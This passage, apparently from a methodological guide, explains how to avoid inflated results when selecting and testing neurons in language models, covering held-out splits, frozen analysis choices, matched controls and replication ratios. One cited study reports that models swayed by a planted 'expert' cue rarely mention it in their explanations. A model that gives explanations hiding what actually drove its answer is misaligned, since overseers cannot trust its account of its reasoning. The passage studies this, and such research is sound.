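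Separating both names and templates reduces the number of usable prompts. With 8 templates and 40 names, there are 320 possible prompts. Giving each side 4 templates and 20 names leaves 80 prompts for selection and 80 for testing. The other 160 are unusable because they combine a name from one side with a template from the other. In a study of GPT-2, Erramilli separated only the names and used the same eight templates throughout. This leaves more prompts usable, but the test uses new names in templates that were also used for selection.

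The method of assigning positions to sets should leave no room for judgement. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sorted 2,116 multiple-choice questions by a hash of each question's identifier and split them into sets of 202, 298 and 1,616. A hash is a string of characters that a fixed formula calculates from a piece of text, and sorting by it gives an effectively random order that anyone can reproduce. Sorting and splitting each type of question separately put every type in all three sets.

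### How many positions to keep for testing

Using more positions for selection gives a better list but leaves fewer for testing, which makes the result less precise. The earlier example of 100,000 neurons with normally distributed true effects (τ = 0.1, σ = 1) shows this tradeoff when the researcher has 200 independent positions.

| Positions for selection | Positions for testing | Top neuron's expected true effect | Standard error of the test | Effect ÷ standard error |
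|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 2.4 |

An even split is a reasonable default, though using anywhere from a quarter to half of the positions for selection works about as well for showing that the top neuron has an effect. A researcher who mainly wants the strongest neurons should use more for selection, while one who expects a small effect, or wants to measure one precisely, should keep more for testing. Eftekharizadeh kept 76% of the questions for the final test, and the largest effect in that test was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the prompt itself. Arora and colleagues could evaluate their verb-agreement neurons on 40 sentence pairs because ablating all of the neurons together had a large effect.

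When positions are plentiful, computing time sets the limit instead. Scoring a position takes about three passes through the model, while testing it by ablating 20 neurons one at a time takes 21, so it makes sense to score many more positions than the researcher has the computing time to test.

Choosing settings such as the length of the list also requires data. If the researcher chooses them by real ablation, it helps to split the positions into three sets: one for ranking the neurons, one for choosing the settings and one for measuring the result.

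### What to freeze besides the list

Freezing the set of neurons is not enough if the researcher can still change how to measure them. The table shows how the held-out results can influence each of the other choices.

| Choice | How held-out data can leak in |
|---|---|
| Length of the list (k) | The researcher tests the top 10, 50 and 200 neurons and reports the length that works best |
| Layer | The researcher runs the test in several layers and reports the one with the largest effect |
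| Sign | A neuron chosen for supporting the behaviour turns out to suppress it, and the researcher counts this as a success |
| Metric | The logit gap doesn't change, so the researcher reports the probability |
| Type of ablation | Zero ablation has a larger effect than mean ablation, so it becomes the main result |
| Replacement values | The researcher calculates a neuron's average activation from all the positions, including the held-out ones |
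| Exclusion rules | The researcher removes a few "unusual" documents after seeing that they weaken the result |
| Pass mark | The required effect was 0.3, the measured effect is 0.22, and the researcher decides that 0.2 is enough |

Four list lengths, two metrics and three types of ablation give 24 possible results. If the neurons have no effect and the results are independent, the best of the 24 will be almost two standard errors above zero on average. In practice the results are correlated, which reduces this inflation but does not remove it. Accepting either sign doubles the chance that a neuron with no effect will pass a one-sided test.

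The choice of layer was central to Eftekharizadeh's study, which asked whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to alter the model's internal record of the expert's choice and see whether the explanation changed.

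For this intervention, Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where a linear model could best recover which option the expert had named, as measured on the development questions. Choosing the layer without looking at the effects of interventions prevents a search for one where the intervention happens to work. However, this rule tends to pick an early layer, where the model still represents the words of the prompt almost literally, even if the explanation depends on a later one. In two of the models, the chosen layers were the second and third. When the intervention has little effect there, it may be in the wrong place.

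This rule is stricter than necessary for a study of neurons. A researcher can choose the layer by its ablation effects on the selection set. As long as the held-out effects play no part in that choice, the measurement on independent held-out positions will still be unbiased for the chosen layer.

The leak through replacement values is usually small. If a neuron's average comes from n held-out positions, each position contributes 1/n of the value that replaces its own activation. Ablation then moves the activation by only (1 − 1/n) times the distance it would move if the average excluded that position. The shortfall is 0.5% with 200 positions but 20% with five, which can happen when the researcher calculates a separate average for each template. Dahiya and Blondin used separate prompts, which avoids the problem.

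A leak can also be a programming mistake. In the GPT-2 study, each prediction method had to choose a single group of heads to ablate on all test prompts. Erramilli reports that an early version of the metric allowed a different choice for each prompt, based on the measured outcomes. An audit caught the error before anyone had opened the validation or test results. Running the whole analysis on made-up data with no effect is an easy way to find such mistakes, since a correct analysis should find no effect.

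The same check can reveal a bad pass mark. In a later experiment, Sion used pairs of puzzles where the right answer switched between two options, and planned to compare the share of pairs with both answers right against a chance level of 25%. But a probe that gives opposite answers to the two puzzles, guessing which answer goes with which puzzle, gets both right half the time. This kind of guessing passed the test in every simulation, so Sion replaced the pass mark before collecting the data.

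The pass criterion has to stay the same once the results are known, even when the outcome is awkward. A fourth model passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one of two interventions, but that intervention's edits were about three times larger than one control's and twelve times larger than the other's. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the imbalance, and did not rescale the edits or change the criterion afterwards.

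A frozen list also lets researchers test a claim on a different kind of text. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba models, which process text with a running memory instead of attention. They used Wikipedia text to find units that respond strongly to the token marking the start of a text, then ablated those units on both Wikipedia and a more varied collection. In the smallest model, ablating them raised the prediction error just after that token by 3.76 more than ablating random units did, on both kinds of text. In a larger model, the difference was 2.13 on Wikipedia and 1.64 on the other collection. The units therefore affect prediction on both kinds of text, although a search on the second collection might have picked different ones.

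### Hashes, commits and preregistration

Readers may want evidence that the researcher froze the list before the test. The simplest evidence is a hash of the file that contains the list and settings. Changing one neuron in the file changes the hash, so if the researcher publishes the hash first and the file later, anyone can check that the file is the same. The hash alone doesn't show when the researcher made it, or how many other lists they hashed and never revealed.

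A commit is a saved version of a project in a system such as Git, with its own hash and date. The date comes from the researcher's computer, whose clock can be set to any time, and the owner of a private project can rewrite its history. Uploading the commit to a public site adds a record outside the researcher's control. Erramilli used private commits and correctly says they document the order of access to the data but are not an independent preregistration.

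A public preregistration puts the plan in an independent registry, which proves that it existed by the registration date and lets readers check whether the final paper leaves out any predictions. Jiang and Zhang, who describe their study as preregistered, predicted that at least three of four other measures would pick out largely the same units as their own, with a Jaccard index above 0.4. The actual values were 0.07 to 0.15. They reported the failed prediction, though the comparison would have been easy to omit without a plan on record.

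None of these records shows that the researcher had not already looked at the test data. Sion required authorisation to open the test set and logged access to it, but acknowledges that this would not stop an administrator. Better evidence comes from test data that did not exist when the researcher froze the plan. If the prompts are built from templates, the researcher can easily arrange this by registering a program that generates the test prompts from a random seed, and taking the seed from a lottery draw held after the registration date.

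Mistakes in the record are usually easy to fix because the researcher can repeat a run exactly. Erramilli found that the seal for one set of measurements was missing a file, set the measurements aside without looking at them, added the file to the seal and ran everything again. The two sets of results were identical.

### When there are too few positions to split

Some behaviours are so rare that half the data would not be enough for either selecting neurons or testing them. Cross-fitting uses every document for both, but never in the same round. The researcher divides the documents into, say, five folds, chooses neurons on four, measures them on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing. Ambroise and McLachlan similarly repeated gene selection in every round of testing.

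Interpreting the average is harder. Suppose a researcher with 50 documents picks the top neuron each time.

| Fold used for testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron chosen on the other four | A | A | B | A | C |
| Its effect on the test fold | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.02 |

The average of 0.20 estimates how well the method works, meaning the average true effect of the neurons it picks from samples of 40 documents. It is not the effect of neuron A, B or C, so it is useful for comparing two scoring methods but much less useful for identifying a specific neuron in a paper.

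Reporting neuron A because it won most often doesn't solve the problem, since all 50 documents helped select it. This holds even if A came top in all five folds. The cross-fitted average would then be A's average over all 50 documents, which is the figure the researcher would have got without splitting. Cross-fitting is unbiased over many repetitions of the study, including those where the folds select different neurons. If A is far ahead of the other neurons, the folds would all select it in nearly every repetition, so the bias is small. If many neurons are almost tied, unanimity is a sign that A had an unusually lucky sample.

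Selective inference takes a different approach. It uses the same data for selection and testing, and corrects the calculation for the selection. Suppose the top neuron's observed mean is 4.6 standard errors above zero and the runner-up's is 4.4. An ordinary test would give a p-value of about two in a million. But with the runner-up at 4.4, a neuron could come first only by scoring above 4.4, so the fair comparison is with other scores above 4.4. If the errors are independent and normal, the corrected p-value is

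p = [1 − Φ(4.6)] / [1 − Φ(4.4)] = 0.39,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. The top neuron's narrow lead is therefore no evidence that it has an effect. If its observed mean were 6.0 standard errors and the runner-up's still 4.4, the p-value would be about 0.0002.

The method can miss real effects. If two neurons with strong effects have nearly equal scores, each makes the evidence for the other look weak. The calculation also requires known standard errors and an exact description of how the researcher chose the neurons, and it becomes more complicated when the neurons' errors are correlated. It can handle "the top 20 by mean score", but no simple formula covers a list that someone shortened by hand after reading descriptions of the neurons. In most studies, writing more prompts is easier than using this method.

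### Using a held-out set more than once

A held-out set stops being independent once its results influence the list of candidate neurons. Suppose a researcher tests 100 neurons that have no effect, each with a standard error of 0.1, and drops those with a negative result. About 50 remain, with an average measured effect of 0.08. If the effects are additive, ablating all 50 together on the same held-out set will appear to change the logit gap by about 4, although the true effect is zero.

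Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated something similar in *The reusable holdout* (2015). They built a classifier from random variables that had no relation to the labels, using the held-out data to help decide which variables to keep. It appeared to beat chance on the held-out data but did no better than guessing on new data.

They also proposed a way to reuse held-out data safely. The researcher sends each question to a program that compares the answer on the selection set with the answer on the held-out set. If the two are close, the program returns the selection-set answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and the researcher uses up part of a fixed allowance. The noise has to be large enough to hide individual examples, so the method suits large datasets. With a few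 hundred positions, keeping a second test set unopened is simpler.

Others allow only one use of the test set. In Sion's main test, the probe identified the unchosen path in both puzzles of a pair 2% of the time, while a simple method using the prompt's text and the model's choice did so 19.5% of the time. Sion then declared the test set "consumed" and looked for the cause of the failure in the development data. Eftekharizadeh's software prevents a test from being run twice.

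One of Eftekharizadeh's results shows why such strictness matters. On the 298 questions of the middle set, an intervention on Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of +0.0018, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the larger test set, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero, so a researcher who had stopped at the middle set would have reported an effect that the test did not support.

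Dahiya and Blondin applied the same caution to their choice of training checkpoint. They studied the saved copy of the model with the lowest accuracy. Picking the lowest score exaggerates how low the accuracy is, so they repeated the choice with a separate set of names and got the same checkpoint.

### Objections to splitting

Splitting the positions is usually worthwhile because an unbiased measurement matters more than a slightly stronger neuron. The most common objection is that splitting wastes data. In the example with 200 positions, selecting on all of them would give a top neuron with an expected true effect of 0.36, compared with 0.31 when half are kept for testing. But the researcher would then report an effect of about 0.54, and could only tell how much of it was real by relying on a correction and its assumptions.

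Positions are also easy to produce in much of this research, because a program can fill a template with new names in seconds. Templates are more often scarce, and writing ten more would improve the study more than refining the statistics.

A separate test is worth running even when an effect seems too large to need one, because large effects take few new positions to confirm. In the earlier example, ten neurons had a true effect of 1. If σ is 1, 25 new positions give a standard error of 0.2, which is enough to confirm an effect of that size and to identify a neuron that has none.

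Freezing everything restricts only the final test, so researchers can still make discoveries. On the selection set, they can try any score, layer or metric as often as they like. Eftekharizadeh, for example, abandoned two methods during development before settling on a third. An unexpected finding in the held-out data is still worth reporting as a hypothesis for another study to test.

The objection to splitting is correct for a claim about a single input, because other sentences can't confirm or refute what ablation did in that one. The researcher should still say how they chose the sentence, since the most striking example out of 500 is not representative of the other 499. But a researcher who ablates a neuron in one sentence about Texas and then calls it a "state capital neuron" is making a claim about many other sentences, and needs held-out positions to support that claim.

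## Testing the frozen set on held-out positions

Once the list is frozen, the final test has five steps.

1. Ablate or patch the frozen neurons at the held-out positions.
2. Average the effect within each independent unit, such as a document or template.
3. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling those units.
4. Give matched control neurons the same intervention.
5. Compare the held-out effect with the effect on the selection set.

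### Why new attribution scores are not enough

Scoring the neurons again on the held-out positions removes only the errors that vary from position to position, though it would be quicker than ablating them. Suppose a neuron's contribution to the logit gap is the square of its activation. At an activation of 2, the contribution is 4 and the gradient is 4, so the score a × g is 8, twice the effect of zero ablation. The same doubling occurs at every position, old or new. Ranking by score favours neurons with inflated scores like this one, and their scores will be inflated again on the held-out set.

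*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes the same problem, the winner's curse, in research on policies such as which city to send each refugee to. Researchers often use a predictive model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. Of 53 such studies in one journal, 35 evaluated the policy with the same model that had chosen it, and only four fitted a separate model to held-out data. A separate model removes the winner's curse only if its predictions are unbiased.

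Their simplest example is a treatment that can take any value from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a peak, then falls to zero at a treatment of 1. If the outcome peaks at 1 when the treatment is 0.9, the best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 0.95. On this line, the best treatment is 1, with a predicted outcome of 0.95, but the real outcome there is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because with enough data both halves give the same line. The line also looks accurate, with a mean squared error of only 0.03, because it is badly wrong only in the small region the optimiser picks.

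Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placements in which no policy could do better than random assignment. When they evaluated the chosen policy with a model, it still appeared to raise employment by around 60%.

An attribution score also predicts an intervention's effect without performing the intervention. In the earlier example of 100,000 neurons with normally distributed true effects (τ = 0.1), suppose each neuron's score has a fixed error, drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even with unlimited positions, the top score would be about 0.62, while that neuron's expected true effect would be 0.31. Scoring it on new positions would give 0.62 again, so the result would appear to replicate perfectly. Real approximation errors are usually much smaller, but ablating 20 neurons takes so few runs that there is little reason to rely on scores.

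If the held-out set is too large to ablate the neurons at every position, the researcher can ablate them at a random sample of positions, subtract the score from the real effect at each one, and add the average difference to the average score for the whole set. This estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor. Bastani and colleagues recommend an estimator based on the same principle when the probability of each past decision is known.

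### Effects and intervals

Suppose a researcher has frozen a set of 20 neurons for verb agreement and has ten held-out templates, each filled with 20 pairs of nouns, giving 200 positions. The researcher sets all 20 neurons to their average activations on the selection set and measures the effect as the resulting fall in the logit gap.

| Held-out template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
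|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the gap | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.02 |

The average fall is 0.44. To get a 95% interval, the researcher draws ten templates with replacement from the original ten, averages their effects, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages run from about 0.26 to 0.59. This method gives a slightly too narrow interval with so few templates. The standard formula based on the t distribution gives a wider one, from 0.24 to 0.64.

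Resampling the 200 positions instead would be a mistake, because positions from one template tend to have similar effects. If the effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 across positions, the interval would be about 0.37 to 0.51, which is far too narrow for a claim about new templates.

Testing a claim about each of the 20 neurons requires ablating each one separately and correcting for 20 tests. Freezing the list lowers the threshold for significance. With the Bonferroni correction, a neuron on a list of 20 needs an effect 2.8 standard errors above zero, compared with 4.9 in a search through 100,000 neurons.

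### Matched controls

Ablating any 20 neurons might weaken verb agreement a little, so the test needs matched controls. A matched control is another set with the same number of neurons in each layer, and sometimes similar activation sizes. It gets the same intervention at the same positions. Suppose the researcher draws 99 such sets at random. Their average effect is 0.03 and the largest is 0.21, well below 0.44.

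The p-value is (b + 1) / (R + 1), where R is the number of random sets and b is the number with an effect at least as large as the frozen set's. If the frozen set were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in R + 1 chance of having the largest effect. The p-value here is 1/100, the lowest possible with 99 random sets. With five random sets, the lowest possible value is 1/6, or 0.17. Lazaridis and colleagues used five per model. Their edit to Gemma 4 E4B beat all five both with and without reasoning, but each comparison alone is only modest evidence.

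Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, shows how many random sets a study may need. The study looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, that respond to particular Python constructs, such as `for` loops. For each of 16 constructs, Wilam zeroed the 7,373 neurons (5%) that responded most strongly and measured the prediction error at places where Python's grammar fixes the next token. Wilam then compared each construct's neurons with 320 random sets of the same size.

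At the last of three training checkpoints, the chosen neurons had a larger effect than all 320 random sets for eight constructs, giving each a p-value of 1/321, or 0.003115. Holm's correction for 16 tests requires the smallest p-value to be no higher than 0.05/16, or 0.003125, so 320 sets were barely enough. All eight constructs passed, as did eight at the middle checkpoint and two at the first. With 200 random sets, the lowest possible p-value would have been 0.005, and no construct could have passed.

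Wilam's main claim is about the 16 constructs taken together. In a separate run with 200 random sets, the chosen neurons did more damage than the average random set for 14 of the 16 constructs at the last checkpoint. If each construct were equally likely to fall above or below that average, 14 or more would fall above it only 0.2% of the time. The median extra error was 0.40 nats, which corresponds to cutting the right token's probability by about a third.

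Many papers instead report how many standard deviations the chosen set is above the random average. Wilam avoided this because a few random sets included neurons that the model relies on heavily. At the two later checkpoints, these rare sets made the standard deviation grow as Wilam drew more sets, a problem that a rank among the random sets doesn't have.

Control neurons matched only in number leave other explanations open. Wilam normally compared a neuron's response with its usual activity at the same kind of position. When the comparison ignored position, the chosen neurons had a median effect of 0.73 nats instead of 0.40. Wilam attributes the difference to neurons whose activations are generally large at those positions, since ablation has more effect on large activations. Controls with similar activation sizes would test this explanation.

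*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, used several controls to test different explanations. One removed random neurons from the same type of weight matrix, and another removed neurons with unusually large weights. A third kept removing random neurons to find how many it took to cause similar damage.

Drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the chosen ones can matter too. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) trained a classifier to detect false answers from small sets of neurons, and compared each chosen set with 250 random sets from the same layers. On TriviaQA questions, the chosen neurons beat the random average for every model. But in another comparison, the neurons chosen in Qwen did not beat the random average at any set size. The experiment tested prediction rather than ablation, but it shows how much information random neurons from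 the right layers can carry.

A more demanding control uses neurons that the same procedure selected for another task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that patching neurons chosen for language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for neurons chosen for other kinds of task. Both groups were top-ranked for their own tasks, so the difference can't be due merely to one group being unusually influential. Neurons chosen for the tested task also had the larger effect under zero and mean ablation.

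### The replication ratio

The replication ratio is the held-out effect divided by the selection-set effect, with both measured using the same real intervention. If ablating the 20 neurons lowered the gap by 0.80 on the selection set and 0.44 on the held-out set, the ratio is 0.44/0.80, or 0.55. If we treat the 0.80 as fixed, dividing the ends of the held-out interval by it gives a range of about 0.33 to 0.74.

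A ratio below 1 is normal, because selection inflates the denominator. In the example of 100,000 neurons, the expected ratio for the top neuron is the shrinkage factor, τ² / (τ² + s²). This is 0.09 with 10 selection positions, 0.5 with 100 and 0.91 with 1,000. A ratio of 0.5 would be unsurprising after selection on 100 positions, but after selection on 1,000 it would suggest another cause, such as held-out positions that differ in kind from the selection positions.

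The ratio means little when the selection-set effect is small, because dividing by a number near zero could give almost any result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a model's behaviour a circuit preserves, with 0 for a fully ablated model and 1 for full recovery. For one gradient method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 on the version of the task that the researchers had used to find them, and four of those scored zero or less.

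Few studies seem to publish the effect of one frozen set of neurons on both selection and held-out data. Lazaridis and colleagues do, and the table gives their loop counts in 128 selection runs and 96 held-out runs. The ratio compares percentage reductions because the unedited models looped at different rates in the two sets of runs.

| Frozen edit | Loops in selection runs | Loops in held-out runs | Reduction in selection runs | Reduction in held-out runs | Ratio |
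|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B, three neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 86% | 89% | 1.04 |
| 31B, 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 93% | 77% | 0.83 |
| E2B, two neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 100% | 83% | 0.83 |
| E2B, one neuron | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |

The two edits to E2B did equally well in the selection runs and differed only in the held-out runs. The counts are small, so one more or one fewer held-out loop would change either E2B ratio by 0.17. A high ratio also doesn't remove the need for controls. With reasoning on, the two-neuron edit did no better in the held-out runs than some random edits.

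### A successful replication without specific content

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small, single-author preprint, also reports both effects. It includes a set of neurons that passes nearly every test described so far but still doesn't support the obvious interpretation.

In the first of two studies, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten questions about capital cities. Each had two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and the metric was the gap between the logits of the right and wrong letters. Yavuz zeroed every neuron in two layers, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. The candidate set was the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by attribution score.

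Zeroing all twelve neurons cut the gap by 27% on the selection questions and by 24% on ten new ones, a ratio of 0.89. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 1% or less. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten selection questions, and it ranked first on all ten new questions when Yavuz repeated the selection on them. These results do not establish that the neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

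Yavuz then replaced the twelve activations with their values from other capital questions. If the neurons carried information about Paris, values from a question about another city should have disrupted the answer. The gap changed by 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter.

Each of the twelve neurons has nearly the same activation on every question. The typical activation size was 2.53, and a neuron's activation typically differed by only 0.12 from its average on the other questions. Zeroing the neurons removes a signal that the model depends on, but this signal is the same whichever capital the question asks about. This consistency probably also explains the high ratio, since it leaves little sampling error to inflate the selection result.

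Passing a held-out test shows that an effect is repeatable, but not what the neurons represent. To show that, the researcher needs a content-matched control, which keeps the same neurons but replaces their activations with values from a similar input with different content. Comparing against random neurons isn't enough, because it tests whether the choice of neurons matters, not whether the information in them does.

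The control can only detect content that differs between the two inputs. All of Yavuz's prompts were two-option questions about capitals, so the neurons may carry something these prompts share, such as the answer format. Yavuz claims only to have found no evidence of content specific to a question. In a study of verb agreement, the researcher could swap in activations from a sentence whose subject has the same grammatical number, then from one whose subject has the opposite number. If the neurons carry the subject's number, the first swap should have little effect and the second a large one.

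### Neurons for one chain of questions

Yavuz's second study followed a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz looked for the same kind of effect in three much smaller models, but did not test the original 18 neurons.

The questions take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba before it can name Scar. Yavuz calls each sequence a chain, and used 10 or 11 chains that each model could already answer. For each chain, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never had this effect.

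The table gives median effects as a multiple of the original gap between the two answers, so a value above 1 means the model switches to the intermediate answer. For the third column, Yavuz patched the same neurons on a different chain, using that chain's own first step. For the last column, Yavuz patched the neurons on their own chain, using activations from another chain's two-step question.

| Model | Own chain | Different chain | Own chain, activations from another chain |
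|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.52 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.89 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.82 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

On different chains, the neurons had 5 to 12% of their original effect. This would refute a claim that they handle two-step questions in general, but it is expected if each set is specific to its own chain. The results for rephrased questions support the second interpretation. Yavuz measured the effects of all 4,095 non-empty subsets of each set of twelve, and subsets with larger effects on one phrasing also tended to have larger effects on others, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. These correlations show that the same neurons matter across phrasings, but not that they matter equally, because a rank correlation would stay the same if every effect on one phrasing were halved.

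In the last column, activations from an unrelated chain had about half the effect of those from the matching first step, although the intervals are wide. Some of the original effect therefore comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba", and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer.

The sets also contained neurons that weren't necessary for the effect. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight of the twelve were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

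The study used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and only one random set per question. The intervals for different chains are probably too narrow because they treat each pair of chains as independent, though many pairs share a chain. Yavuz lists the changes made after seeing data. One replaced an early version of mean ablation that had calculated the averages from the test questions.

### Inputs hidden by an average

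In the verb-agreement example, the average fall of 0.44 combines two very different groups of templates. The first eight average 0.57 and the last two average −0.07. The interval of 0.26 to 0.59 describes the uncertainty of the average, not the range of effects across templates, so it doesn't show this split. Adding more templates in the same proportions would narrow the interval without removing the exceptions.

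Suppose templates 9 and 10 are the only ones with a relative clause, as in "The secretaries that the manager likes". The model may use other neurons for these sentences. The researcher noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so testing it would require new templates with relative clauses. Until then, the paper should give the overall result as planned and show the two exceptions beside it.

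Shilov and colleagues found exceptions of this kind for the six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed them very little. But a small cluster of prompts was almost unaffected, including common phrases like "to give you an", where the next word is "example". They would have missed these exceptions if they had sampled only prompts where the group passed.

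Makou and colleagues also warn that a circuit's overall score can hide failures on individual inputs. The simplest remedy is to plot the effects for all units and report what share show little or no effect and what share show the opposite effect. A position where the gap moves the wrong way is a real exception to the average, not measurement error.

### Partial and failed replications

A replication fails when the held-out interval rules out any effect large enough to matter. If the interval includes both zero and a substantial effect, the result is inconclusive. With a selection-set effect of 0.80, a held-out interval of −0.05 to 0.09 would be a failure, while −0.30 to 0.50 would mean the test was too small. When Lazaridis and colleagues disabled larger components instead of neurons in Gemma 4 26B, the held-out loop rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, with an interval from a 3.1-point rise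 to a 9.4-point fall. They call this result inconclusive.

For the one-neuron edit to E2B, they report that the original result was correct for the selection runs but did not generalise as well. In the held-out runs, the edit stopped five loops and started three. If it were equally likely to stop or start a loop, a split at least this uneven would happen 73% of the time. They also report that the model finished its answer naturally in 81 of 96 held-out runs, down from 90, a side effect that the loop count would have missed.

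A set can also pass one kind of test and fail another. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes sets of 53 to 92 neurons that help a classifier tell AI-written text from human writing. For five of the six text generators, ablating these neurons lowered accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, close to the result for random neurons. But copying in activations from other texts changed the classification of human writing 10 to 16 times as often as doing so with random neurons. The paper concludes that the neurons are sufficient to change the classification but mostly not necessary for it, since the classifier can use thousands of others.

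If only some of the neurons replicate, the report should still cover every neuron on the frozen list. Suppose that 12 of the 20 verb-agreement neurons have a clear effect when ablated one at a time, six are inconclusive and two have the opposite effect. The main result is still the effect of all 20. The effect of the best 12 on the same positions would be inflated, because those positions were used to choose them.

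Replacing the other eight with the next neurons in the ranking causes the same problem. If a neuron passes when its measured effect is at least 1.64 standard errors above zero, a neuron with no effect has a 5% chance of passing. A researcher who keeps trying such neurons will need 20 attempts on average to find one that passes, and its measured effect will average about 2.1 standard errors above zero.

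*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a worse case, in which a change is harmful and the standard error of its measured effect is as large as the harm. If both are 0.1, the change looks beneficial 16% of the time. In those cases its measured benefit averages about 0.05, which is about 0.15 too high.

The researcher therefore has to test both the 12 neurons that already passed and the eight replacements on new held-out positions.

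## Judging a published claim about a set of neurons

Readers can usually work out, without rerunning a paper's experiments, how much its selection of neurons could have inflated the result. The table lists six things to look for.

| Question | A good answer | What a reader can conclude if the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many neurons did the researchers search? | The total they scored, with the layers and tokens covered | The likely inflation is unknown, though the model's published dimensions give an upper limit on the number of neurons |
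| How many independent texts did they use? | A count of documents, templates or questions, as well as tokens | The confidence intervals may be too narrow |
| Did any text serve for both selection and testing? | Separate sets, split by document or template | The effect may be real, but its size may be too high |
| When did they fix the length of the list (k) and the layer? | Before the test, ideally with a dated record | The published setting may be the best of several |
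| Which controls did they run? | Random neurons from the same layers, given the same intervention. A claim about content also needs a content-matched control | Disturbing other neurons might have had the same effect |
| Do they print both effect sizes? | The selection-set and held-out effects of the same intervention | With only the held-out effect, there is no replication ratio, but the main evidence is there. With only the selection-set effect, the figure is probably too high |

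Researchers who don't report how they split their data may still have split it properly. Asking them often resolves the question, as it did for Vul and colleagues.

Readers can also check whether luck could explain a reported effect. Suppose a paper searches all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and reports an effect of 0.60 for the top one, with a standard error of 0.13. That effect is 4.6 standard errors above zero. If none of the neurons had any effect, the largest of that many estimates would still average 4.7 standard errors above zero, so luck alone could explain the result. With a standard error of 0.06, the effect would be ten standard errors above zero, which is far too large to be luck if the errors are roughly normal.

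### Hallucination neurons

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when this will happen. They also claim that strengthening these neurons makes the model too compliant, and that the neurons form during pre-training, before developers teach the model to follow instructions.

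They asked six models questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and sampled ten answers to each question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, leaving out those where it said it didn't know. They then scored every MLP neuron at each token with a measure called CETT:

CETT = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖h‖,

where a is the neuron's activation, ‖w‖ is the length of its row in the output projection and ‖h‖ is the length of the MLP's whole output. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a row of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 20, scores 0.05.

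CETT measures how much a neuron adds to its layer's output, whether or not the addition changes the answer. It contains no gradient, so it is not an attribution score in the sense used so far. A similar score did badly in Shilov and colleagues' comparison.

Gao and colleagues chose neurons by training a classifier on CETT scores, rather than taking the neurons with the highest scores. They averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and separately over the other tokens, and trained the classifier to pick out the answer tokens of false answers. An L1 penalty, based on the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights, pushed most of the weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons", which make up about 35 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B.

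The next table applies the checklist.

| Question | Gao and colleagues | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons searched | Every MLP neuron in each model | The search is easy to reconstruct |
| Independent texts | 2,000 questions per model | Gemma has 174 neurons for every question, so many different sets could separate true answers from false ones |
| Overlap | The classifier also faced three other datasets, and the interventions used four separate benchmarks | Noise in the original 2,000 questions cannot explain success on the other datasets |
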